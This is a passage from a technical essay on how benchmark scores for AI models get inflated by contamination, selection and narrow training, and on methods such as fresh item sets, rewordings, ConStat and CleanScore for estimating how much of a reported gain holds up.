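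An exam can be fresh for one model but not for another. *Seirênes* (2026) points out that AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but before the release of the Qwen3 models. AIME 2026 is fresh for both. A model's release date is a safer test of freshness than its stated training cutoff, because developers may add newer data in the last stages of training.

Two models with different cutoffs allow a better comparison than one model alone. Take these invented scores:

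| Problems published | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two cutoffs | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| After both cutoffs | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Only the newer model could have trained on the first group of problems. The older model had trained on neither group, and its score still fell by 10 points, so the later problems are probably harder and contamination probably doesn't explain all of the newer model's 20-point fall. On the probit scale, the same increase in difficulty would lower the newer model's score from 80 to about 72. It scored 60, and exposure to the first group might explain the remaining 12 points.

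When a comparison tests only one model, a change in problem difficulty is easy to mistake for contamination. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model with a July 2024 cutoff scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% on AIME 2025. The main difference was how often it finished its reasoning. It finished 62.0% of the time on the old problems and 36.7% on the new ones, and its answer was correct whenever it finished a new problem.

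On the old problems, it also gave the right answer in 6.6% of the cases where it did not finish, possibly because it had memorised those answers. Those cases add only about 2.5 points to its score. The researchers attribute the rest of the gap to harder or less familiar problems. Memorisation could still have played a larger part, since a model may finish sooner on a problem it has seen before.

### When a date comparison misses exposure

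Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) report in *Test of Time* that the result of a date comparison also depends on how the questions are worded. They collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, turn the theorems into 1,643 questions. They then tested eight models with different cutoffs. Scores did not fall on questions from papers published after the cutoff, and on average they rose by 2.2 points.

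The researchers next blanked out terms in the papers' abstracts and had models fill them in. This time, scores fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points for the three models tested on these papers. Three older models, tested on papers from an earlier study, lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o had previously shown a clear fall. The fall disappeared after o4-mini rewrote 400 of the problem statements without changing the solutions. Rewording does not always remove the whole fall. On questions about news events, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 points to 5.0.

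A further experiment used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. The researchers estimated how much each of 10,000 training documents had influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions that a model had rewritten. The rewritten questions apparently did little to make OLMo 2 recall the papers.

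A score that holds steady across the cutoff is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't seen the material. The score may still not be inflated much, because if rewording keeps a model from recalling the source, recall adds few points on the reworded questions. Recall could still inflate the score on the originals. Difficulty may also have changed across the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later papers may have yielded easier questions, which would explain the rise in scores and could also have hidden a small fall.

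### Is it enough to keep the items secret?

New items stop being a fresh test once developers can train on them, so many benchmark owners keep theirs private. But outsiders can't check a private test for faults, and Balunovic and colleagues point out that owners have sometimes given selected organisations access. Testing a closed model also means sending the items to its developer, which risks a leak. GSM1k was run on closed models despite this risk, but a few unused problems were kept in reserve in case the others leaked.

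A private set can also reward the wrong skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of six AI developers and their customers. Moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the private items rewarded. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test, since every actor was simulated.

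Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at 60 real benchmarks to find out which ones keep separating the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models score too close together to tell apart and are near the best score that any model has reached. Their index is

saturation = exp(−(lead/standard error)²),

where the lead is the best model's score minus the fifth best model's. The index is 1 when the two tie and approaches 0 as the lead grows. It was at least 0.7, which they count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

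That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To limit the influence of very large tests, they treat a test with n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 90% on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 86%. This lead is 2.8 standard errors by the ordinary formula, which is fairly convincing, but only half a standard error by theirs, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. Switching to the ordinary formula would move 82% of the benchmarks into a different one of the five saturation bands, though it would change their order much less.

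Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. The effect of size comes partly from the saturation index itself, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This might be because experts write harder questions, but expert-assembled benchmarks also differed in age from the others, so Akhtar and colleagues treat the link with caution.

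They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on hidden test data alone to prevent it. The advice may be right, but their sample had only 4 private benchmarks against 56 public ones. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Saturation is different from inflation. A benchmark can saturate because the best models have all mastered the task, while an inflated score is higher than the model would get on fresh items. GSM8K was close to saturated in 2024, yet the leading models scored almost as high on GSM1k. On GPQA, by contrast, ERNIE-5.5-Flash's clear lead may have come entirely from items it could recite. Keeping answers secret can help prevent such inflation by keeping them out of training data, but it can't stop models from getting better at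 the task. AIME 2026 was nearly saturated within about three months of the exam, and hiding its problems would probably have made little difference.

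## Seeing whether the gain carries over to altered tasks and other tests

A gain can hold in full on fresh items and still depend on their form. Olmo 3 improved by about 22 points on MuSR stories it had never trained on, probably in part because they followed the same template as its training stories. To find out how widely a gain applies, an evaluator has to change the tasks themselves, first a little and then a lot. But larger changes also create more reasons for a score to fall even if the gain is real.

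### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

To keep its DeepSWE tasks out of training data, the company Datacurve wrote them from scratch, in five programming languages, and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. Agents work without internet access and attempt the full set four times. According to Epoch AI, an attempt counts as a failure if the agent runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text its model can handle at once. Developers can still train models on similar tasks once the benchmark is known.

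MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo presented in October 2026, tests for the effects of such practice. They changed a requirement or the starting code in 89 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that these changes sharply lowered many agents' scores.

The benchleaking researchers repeated the comparison on two models. They used one harness throughout, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one:

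| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% | 8.0 |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% | 5.5 |
| Score drop | 13.3 | 15.8 | |

If we treat repeated attempts at a task as independent, each drop has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Kimi's lead shrank by 2.5 points, a gain retention of 0.69, but that change has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily explain it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both scores overstate how well the models handle altered tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Kimi's lead would last.

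The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. This is plausible for Kimi K3.1, whose output also included rules from another benchmark's hidden tests. However, a model that was never trained on DeepSWE might also do worse on the altered tasks.

### Harder or just unfamiliar?

An added requirement can lower an agent's score even without overfitting. An agent that solves 76% of the original tasks and meets the added requirement 83% of the time would score about 63% on the altered tasks. A changed requirement can also conflict with the project's conventions. If every other file in a project has capital letters in its name, a careful programmer might overlook the instruction to use lowercase. The new tests may also have faults, since far fewer people have used them.

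The best control is to alter some unpublished tasks in the same way and see how far scores fall on those:

drop due to familiarity = drop on published tasks − drop on unpublished tasks.

If altering the published tasks lowers a model's score by 14 points and altering the unpublished ones lowers it by 9, familiarity with the published tasks probably accounts for about 5 of the 14 points. *VeRA* allowed a similar comparison with its variants of contest problems, which lowered scores far more on AIME 2024 than on the less widely used Beyond-AIME.

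An evaluator without unpublished tasks can use the same controls as for a fresh set, either people who know neither version or an older model that solves enough of the original tasks for a drop to show. For Kimi K3.1, the obvious choice is its predecessor, K3. If K3 lost only 5 points on the altered tasks, the extra 11 that K3.1 lost would suggest that its later training was the cause.

An evaluator can also run the original tests on every patch that failed the altered ones. A patch that passes the original tests has solved the original task instead of the one in the instructions. Agents sometimes misread instructions for reasons other than having seen the original task, so the evaluator also needs to compare the number of these patches with the number from a model that hasn't seen it.

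### An earlier dispute over altered problems

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K math problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 test sets of 100 problems each. Each model's score varied from set to set, and most models did worse on average than on the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns they had seen in training instead of reasoning.

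Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that chance alone would produce much of the variation. For a model that solves 80% of such problems, the highest and lowest of 50 scores could differ by as much as 18 points by chance. For most individual models, the average drop was also too small to rule out chance. They added that the templates often produced larger numbers than those in the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder.

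The criticism doesn't show that the models were reasoning well. Chance is a less likely explanation when nearly every model's score falls than when only one does, although larger numbers in the altered questions could also cause the fall. When Zhang and colleagues built GSM1k, they controlled for number size by discarding new items until the sizes of the answers matched those in the original benchmark. Anyone who generates variants automatically can do the same.

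### Getting it right every time

Altered items can also test whether a model succeeds reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers published about a fifth of the questions and tested 18 models.

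The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries at each family, they always got at least one right. But when all four had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%, and individual models scored from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Random errors alone would account for most of this fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will be right four times in a row with probability 0.97⁴, or 89%. The observed 86% is close to that, so it does not by itself suggest that rewording a question makes these models fail. The same applies to lower scores in the table. One model got at least one answer right in nearly every family but all four right in only 18.6% of them. A model that was right on a random two thirds of its tries would have almost exactly those scores.

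The total of about 88% could come from scattered slips, or from the model always failing one variant in every eighth family. Repeating identical questions would separate the two cases, because the model would answer correctly on some repeats if its error was a random slip, but on none if it was a real blind spot.

Requiring four correct answers in a row also widens the gaps between models that score near 100%. Again assuming random errors, raising the single-try score from 96% to 98% raises the four-in-a-row score from 85% to 92%, so the same improvement appears as 7 points instead of 2. An evaluator who wants to know whether a gain lasted therefore has to compare single tries with single tries, or runs of four with runs of four. The stricter score is still more useful to someone who wants an agent to do the same simple job thousands of times without supervision.

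Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with it than with text and symbols. A gain from longer reasoning may therefore carry over well to new written questions but poorly to questions about pictures.

### When a benchmark gets a harder successor

Benchmark makers usually replace a test when it becomes too easy or too familiar, and the same models often have scores on both versions. A recent example is FrontierCode, which grades whether a project's maintainers could accept an agent's code, not just whether the code works. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, gives eight models' scores on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The last column shows how far each model's 2.0 score is from a straight line fitted to all the models except SWE-2.

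| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Score drop | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 | −9.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 | −0.8 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 | +1.6 |

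The average drop is 20 points. On its own, this is almost no evidence for or against overfitting, because Cognition set out to make the new version harder. The differences between the drops are more informative, but a large drop is not always suspicious. Grok lost twice as many points as Opus and is still slightly above the line. The line has a slope of 2.6, so a lead of 3 points on the old version typically became a lead of about 8 on the new one. Seven of the eight models are within 1.6 points of the line.

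SWE-2 is the exception. Its old score predicts about 34 on the new version, but it scored 23.9. It fell from third place to sixth, and its 2.4-point lead over Grok became a 4.7-point deficit. Anyone who chose SWE-2 over Grok because of the old scores would have good reason to reconsider.

The table doesn't show why SWE-2 fell so far. Its developer may have tuned it to tasks like those in the old version, or it may be weak at something only the new version tests. The new tasks come from 55% more projects and include security fixes and performance improvements. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases 25% larger.

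The new tasks are also graded more strictly. They have 43% more "blocking" criteria, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. If a model were equally likely to pass every blocking criterion, this alone would lower a score of 55 to about 42 and a score of 44 to about 31, a loss of about 13 points in each case. Stricter grading could therefore explain much of the average drop, but not why the drops range from 9 to 26 points, unless some models handle the added criteria much better than others.

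That may well be the case. Many of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting conditions that the instructions don't state but a good engineer would infer. For example, the instructions may report a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and the agent should fix both. An agent that has mostly practised on fully specified tasks may fix only the reported one. That would be a real weakness that the old scores partly hid.

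Another change is that the reference solution differs from the fix the project adopted in 80% of the new tasks, compared with 60% in FrontierCode 1.0, so remembering the public fix would help a model less. Chance also affects the scores. More than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours on every task they wrote, so the benchmark is unlikely to be large, and the standard errors could be several points. Each model is also reported at the reasoning effort where it scored best, which slightly inflates the scores.

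Two further checks would help explain SWE-2's result. One is to grade its solutions to the new tasks without the added thoroughness criteria. If its score then returned to the line, the problem would be incomplete work, not overfitting to the old tasks. The other is to compare the models only on new tasks that resemble the old ones in size and type. If SWE-2's score were still far below the line, tuning to the old version would be the more likely cause.

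### Training aimed at one coding benchmark

A successor benchmark still measures roughly the same kind of work. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested whether training for SWE-bench makes a model better at coding in general (*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, August 2026). They used seven published models, each made by further training an open model to resolve software issues like those in SWE-bench.

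Shibaev and colleagues chose other tasks that should have favored these models. Django accounts for 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so they built three tests from Django's own code, with 359 test items. In the first, the model writes a missing function from its description. In the second, it completes a half-written function, and in the third, it repairs a broken one using the error report from a failed test run. Django's official tests grade the results. The researchers also used 341 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

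The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the model it was made from. The SWE-bench figures come from the developers' own reports.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
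| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

(DeepSWE-Preview is a model and has no connection with the DeepSWE benchmark.)

The seven models gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench, but their results on other tests improved slightly in 10 cases and got worse in 18. Many of these changes could be due to chance, since a score of 65% on 359 items has a standard error of 2.5 points. The changes were more consistent in direction than in size. Six of the seven models improved slightly at writing functions, so a little of the training may have carried over. Six of the seven got worse at repairing code, which is surprising because that task seems closest to what SWE-bench requires.

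Part of the explanation may be that the models had learned to rely on steps the test didn't allow. SWE-bench agents explore a codebase, run commands and revise their patches over many steps. Shibaev and colleagues gave the models one prompt and allowed one answer, without tools, to isolate the effect of training on the code they write. OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B also sometimes ignored the required output format, which probably accounts for much of their largest losses. Another agent benchmark might therefore have shown more transfer. But a developer who advertises better coding in general is also claiming that the model gives better single answers.

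In a second experiment, Shibaev and colleagues trained two of the underlying models on each of the three Django tasks separately. All six trained models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks, scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons and rose in the remaining 5. The worst drop was in the smaller model trained on completion. Its score for writing functions fell from 52.9% to 19.8%, apparently because it had become fixed on one output format. The trained and untrained tasks used the same codebase and the same one-answer setup, so a lack of tools can't explain the losses.

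All these models are small, with about 7 or 32 billion parameters, and most started with a very low SWE-bench score. Leading developers train on a much wider mix of tasks, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that large differences between generations of models usually show up across many tests. The weak transfer applies mainly when a developer trains for one benchmark and reports the gain on that benchmark alone.

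### Putting different tests on one scale

Most evaluators can't run every model on a new set of tests, but they can check whether a reported score fits the model's other results. Percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because 60% may be excellent on one and poor on another. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) put many benchmarks on one scale by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. The expected score is

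1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because models overlap in the tests they have taken, the method can estimate all these numbers together, even if no model has taken every test.

An evaluator can check a suspicious score by estimating the model's ability from its other results and comparing the score this predicts with the reported one. For example, if the other results give an ability of 2.0, and the benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a steepness of 2, the predicted score is 73%. If the developer reports 88%, the score is 15 points higher than predicted and corresponds to an ability of about 2.5. The ability estimate should exclude the suspicious score, because including it would raise the prediction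 used to check it.

A 15-point difference is unremarkable if the formula's predictions for other models on the same benchmark are typically off by 10 points, but it deserves an explanation if they are typically off by 3. Part of the difference may come from the harness.

Kimi K3 shows the kind of mismatch such a check might find. According to LatchBio, K3 is on par with GPT-5.6 and Mythos on coding benchmarks, but on nearly all of LatchBio's biology benchmarks it performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. K3's focus on graders suggests that Moonshot optimized it for benchmarks, but putting more effort into coding than biology would produce similar scores.

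The main limit of rating models on a single ability scale is that it can't distinguish a specialist from an overfitted model, since both score higher on one test than their overall rating predicts. Comparing the suspicious score with scores on similar benchmarks helps tell them apart. If a model is far ahead on one coding benchmark but not on four others with similar tasks, coding skill is a poor explanation for the lead.

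The method also can't detect inflation that affects all developers' models. If all developers train their new models for the same popular benchmark, the method will underestimate that benchmark's difficulty, and no single model will stand out. Soft contamination could have this effect unintentionally, since equivalents of popular test items are common in training data. If developers train for most of the benchmarks on the scale, the estimated abilities will also be too high.

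### Gains that are real but specialised

A gain that doesn't carry over to other tests can still be worth having. If a newer model keeps its lead on fresh items of the same kind, and after small changes like those real users make, it has learned to do that kind of work better. The gain is then real, though the model's failure to improve on other tests limits where it applies. The SWE-bench models have passed neither check. Their results on other coding tasks show that the training was narrow, but they would have to be tested on new issues from other projects to show whether they became better at resolving issues.

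Buyers can count a specialised gain in full if their own work is similar enough to the benchmark, but the benchmark's name is a poor guide to that. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks. They measured how widely each change is spread across the codebase, how central the affected code is, and what they call novelty:

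novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines removed).

A change that only adds code has a novelty of 1, and one that replaces old code with the same amount of new code has a novelty of 0.5. Every pair of benchmarks differed clearly on at least two of the three measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes.

Three of the benchmarks test whether agents can add features, but the tasks differ. FEA-Bench requires new functions or classes and supplies their names and descriptions. FeatBench requires changes only to existing functions and provides no such hints. FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines of working code and requires the agent to restore the lost functionality. A model could improve a lot at one of these tasks without getting any better at the other two.

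Shayanfar and colleagues also ran six combinations of model and harness on all the tasks. In both model families, Claude and Qwen, agents succeeded more often on changes that were confined to a small part of the codebase and affected less central code. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove these differences cause gains to disappear on other benchmarks. But a team can calculate the same measures for its own past changes and choose the benchmark with the closest values. If the team mostly makes small edits to heavily used shared code, a large gain at adding self-contained functions is weak evidence that a newer model will help.

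## Deciding how much to discount

An evaluator may know that a model recites some test items and was picked as the best of twenty variants, but still not know how much of its 10-point gain to believe. Two published methods give a partial answer by estimating, from scores alone, how many points of a model's result do not carry over to other questions.

### Comparing a model with its peers

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, compare a model with other models on two benchmarks, the one in question and a reference benchmark that tests the same ability. The reference can consist of reworded items, newly generated items or a different existing test. The method has four steps:

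1. Run a group of reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from well-known developers and added one that guesses at random.
2. Fit a smooth curve that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the usual score on the original. The curve corrects for any difference in difficulty.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's original score from its reference score. The estimated inflation is the actual score minus this prediction.
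4. Repeat the calculation many times with resampled items and resampled reference models to get a margin of error.

In one illustration, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the reference. The original is much harder, and other models that score 60% on the reference get only about 37% on it. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, not the 12-point gap between the model's two scores.

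The estimates were accurate in tests where the researchers knew the true inflation. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure it. With newly generated items as the reference, the method flagged 98% of the 61 usable models, and its estimates accounted for 94% of the variation in true inflation.

Applied to two models, the method corrects a gain directly:

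corrected gain = reported gain − (newer model's inflation − older model's inflation).

Mistral 7B, for example, scored 39% on GSM8K, but an estimated 8.3 points of that were inflation. If it had led an uninflated model by 10 points, subtracting the inflation would have left a lead of less than 2 points.

The estimated inflation depends heavily on the reference used for comparison. Reworded items reveal only memorised wording, while new items also reveal memorised problems. A different benchmark also reveals narrow practice for the original test, but it gives the most false alarms. With MathQA as the reference, Phi-2's estimated inflation on GSM8K was 36 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the model could write out its reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA's multiple-choice questions immediately. Phi-2 scored only 6 points lower on GSM1k, a set of new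 human-written problems, than on GSM8K.

The method also measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so it can't detect inflation they all share. A newly announced leading model may also outscore every reference model, leaving the curve with no data in the range the evaluator most needs.

### Comparing the published wording with a rewording

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, published in September, ask a narrower question that needs no reference models. They write two fresh versions of each test item, with the same numbers, facts and answer, and calculate

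advantage = result on the published version − average result on the two fresh versions,

where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average over all items is the model's advantage on the published wording.

Even a model that has never seen the test may have such an advantage, because a rewording can be clumsier than the original. Opoku and Banahene therefore measure the ordinary gap on control items that nobody has ever published. Since the control items may not react to rewording exactly as the benchmark's do, they add an allowance ρ, which they set at 2 points. If the advantage lies between L and U, and the control gap between L′ and U′, then exposure accounts for between

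L − U′ − ρ and U − L′ + ρ

points of the score.

The resulting intervals are wide. Phi-3-mini had an advantage of 1.8 points on 200 GSM8K items and 0.8 points on 60 control items. With both margins of error and the allowance included, exposure could account for anything from about −11 to +13 points. Even this interval, the narrowest of the study's ten, includes values large enough to account for all of a 10-point gain.

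None of the five open models in the study showed a clear advantage on GSM8K or ARC-Challenge, but this is weak reassurance. When Opoku and Banahene planted a 10-point advantage in simulated audits, their full rule detected it in 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. Using the uncorrected advantage, they detected it at least 95% of the time, but that measure can't distinguish exposure from a clumsy rewording. A larger set of control items would help.

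The other weakness, which a larger audit would not fix, is that models can still give memorised answers when questions are reworded. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 leaked GSM8K items. Compared with items that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two wordings would detect only the 6-point difference. They estimate that this kind of audit misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

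One of the four models improved slightly more on the reworded versions of the leaked items than on the published versions, so it appeared to have a disadvantage. On ARC, a leak that raised scores by 49 points left no visible advantage, because the rewordings kept the original answer options.

The *ConStat* experiments support the same conclusion. Among models deliberately trained on GSM8K items, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured against new problems as when measured against rewordings. A comparison with rewordings therefore gives something close to a lower bound. Scaling up the result isn't safe either, because the right multiplier depends on how much of the inflation the rewordings miss. If a model scores 2 points higher on the original items than on the rewordings, the true inflation is 4 points if the rewordings miss half of it and about 8 if they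 miss 76%, with no upper limit if they miss nearly all of it.

### Do whole rankings change?

Inflation matters less when choosing between models if all their scores are inflated by the same amount. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, also from September 2026, tested this using results Dekoninck and colleagues had released for 47 public models on ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. The models ranked in almost the same order on paraphrased items as on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation between rankings on the original items and on newly generated ones was 0.972.

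The researchers also looked for unequal contamination, where one model's advantage on the original items is unusually large compared with other models'. Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only 3 stood out both when the original items were compared with paraphrases and when they were compared with new items. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, at 16.4 points against the paraphrases and 6.1 against the new items.

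The method can detect a distorted ranking. Two models known to have trained on GSM8K's test items fell 10 and 17 places when paraphrases replaced the originals. But because the study measures each public model against the group's median, it can't show how much inflation the models all share. It also relies mainly on paraphrases, which miss much of a leak's effect.

Evidence from late 2026 seems to contradict it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first to last of four when recited items earned no credit, and SWE-2 fell from third to sixth on the new version of FrontierCode. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

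- The statistics hide changes at the top. ERNIE's fall from first to fourth was also a move of three places. If those four models had headed a list of 47 and changed places in the same way, the rank correlation for the whole list would still have been 0.999.
- The models and benchmarks differ. The 47 models date from 2024 or earlier. HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K account for about three quarters of ERNIE's loss, and only GSM8K was among the four older benchmarks.
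- The methods err in opposite directions. Paraphrases tend to understate inflation from a leak, while giving no credit for recited items overstates it.
- FrontierCode 2.0 also changed the tasks and the grading, so SWE-2's fall may reflect a real weakness instead of contamination.

These findings are compatible because the broad order of many models is usually reliable, but it is weak evidence about two close competitors or a model that has just set a record. Record holders are also selected for their high scores. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the top three 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard all had about 9 points of inflation on GSM8K, possibly because thousands of entries had competed for those places. A rate of 3 in 188 is therefore too low a starting estimate for a newly announced leader.

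### What each signal is worth

The comparison should also include whether a model does better with several garbled versions of a question than with one faithful version, although this signal is less well established than the others. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model delete parts of a question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material. Another copy then answered from the combined results. Many models did better this way, and Song and colleagues suggest that the scattered clues helped the models recall the test. But combining several garbled versions may also restore details that any one of them left out, and the experiment used only 100 questions.

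The table lists the main signals, roughly from the most to the least informative about shrinkage.

| Signal | Evidence behind it | Usual false alarm | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model falls further than the older one on a matched fresh set | Strong: a direct measure of the loss. Some model families lost up to 8 points on GSM1k and others almost none | Chance, or new items that happen to suit one model less | Gain |
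| Both models fall equally on a matched fresh set | Strong for the level: ImageNet scores fell by 11 to 14 points while gains held | Harder items | Score |
| Small lead on a small test | Strong: corrected grading reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs on SWE-bench Verified | Few disagreements between the models, which makes a small lead more reliable | Gain |
| Many variants tried | Strong in theory: 2.8 points for the best of ten equal variants on 500 items. Mild in large Kaggle competitions | The developer chose the variant on separate data | Score, and the gain if the older model had fewer tries |
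| Model recites items absent from its prompt | Strong for exposure, weaker for inflation | Predictable items, or items the model could solve anyway | Both |
| Faulty tasks | Strong: audits of SWE-bench found errors in both directions | Details that a skilled engineer would infer | Score, and the gain if the faults favour one model |
| Different harnesses | Moderate: 9.5 points between two setups for Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary variation between reruns | Gain |
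| Fall on altered tasks or a successor test | Moderate: large falls, but few controls for difficulty | Stricter or harder tasks | Score, and the gain if the falls are unequal |
| Better on the published wording than on rewordings | Moderate: misses much of a leak's effect | Clumsy rewordings, which cost clean models 21 points on HellaSwag | Both, as a lower bound |
| Isolated jump on one benchmark | Moderate: seven models trained for SWE-bench rarely improved on other coding tests | Real specialisation, or a different answer format | How widely the gain applies |
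| Test items look familiar to the model | Weak: a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop on GSM1k | Formulaic text | Neither, without another check |
| Better on garbled questions | Weak: one small experiment | Several versions carry more information than one | Neither, without another check |

An evaluator shouldn't subtract a separate penalty for each signal, because recited items, heavy selection and a drop on fresh items may all reflect the same inflated points, which would then be counted several times. A matched fresh set measures most of these effects together. The other signals are most useful for predicting the result of that test and for interpreting it if it is unclear.

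### A worked case

Suppose an older model scores 70% on a public benchmark and a newer one 80%. On 400 fresh items made by the same procedure, they score 66% and 71%. The gain has halved, from 10 points to 5. Without item-by-item results, its standard error is

√(0.66 × 0.34/400 + 0.71 × 0.29/400) = 0.033, or 3.3 points.

The 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 11.4 points, so the fresh result alone is consistent with the gain disappearing entirely or surviving in full.

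The evaluator usually knows more than this. Suppose that before seeing the fresh results, the evaluator expected 8 of the 10 points to last, with a standard deviation of 3. These figures are only an assumption for this example. In practice they would come from past replications and from the signals in the table. The usual way to combine two independent estimates with roughly normal errors is to weight each by one over its squared uncertainty:

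estimate = (8/3² + 5/3.3²) / (1/3² + 1/3.3²) = 6.6 points,

standard deviation = 1/√(1/3² + 1/3.3²) = 2.2 points.

The expectation gets 55% of the weight and the fresh result 45%. The newer model is almost certainly better, and there is about a three in four chance that its true lead is at least 5 points. The estimated gain retention is 0.66, but the 95% range for the gain is wide, from 2.3 to 11 points.

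The next table shows how the answer changes with a different expectation or with four times as many fresh items. The fresh scores are 66% and 71% throughout, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Expected gain | A reason to expect it | Estimate with 400 fresh items | Estimate with 1,600 fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 (2) | Good evidence that the items stayed out of the training data | 8.3 (1.7) | 6.8 (1.3) |
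| 8 (3) | The example above | 6.6 (2.2) | 5.7 (1.4) |
| 8 (6) | Little information about how the developer trained the model | 5.7 (2.9) | 5.2 (1.6) |
| 5 (3) | The best of many variants on a small test | 5.0 (2.2) | 5.0 (1.4) |
| 3 (3) | The newer model recites many items | 3.9 (2.2) | 4.5 (1.4) |

People who start from different expectations end up to 4.4 points apart with 400 items and up to 2.3 points apart with 1,600. An evaluator who can't justify a single expectation should report the results for two or three.

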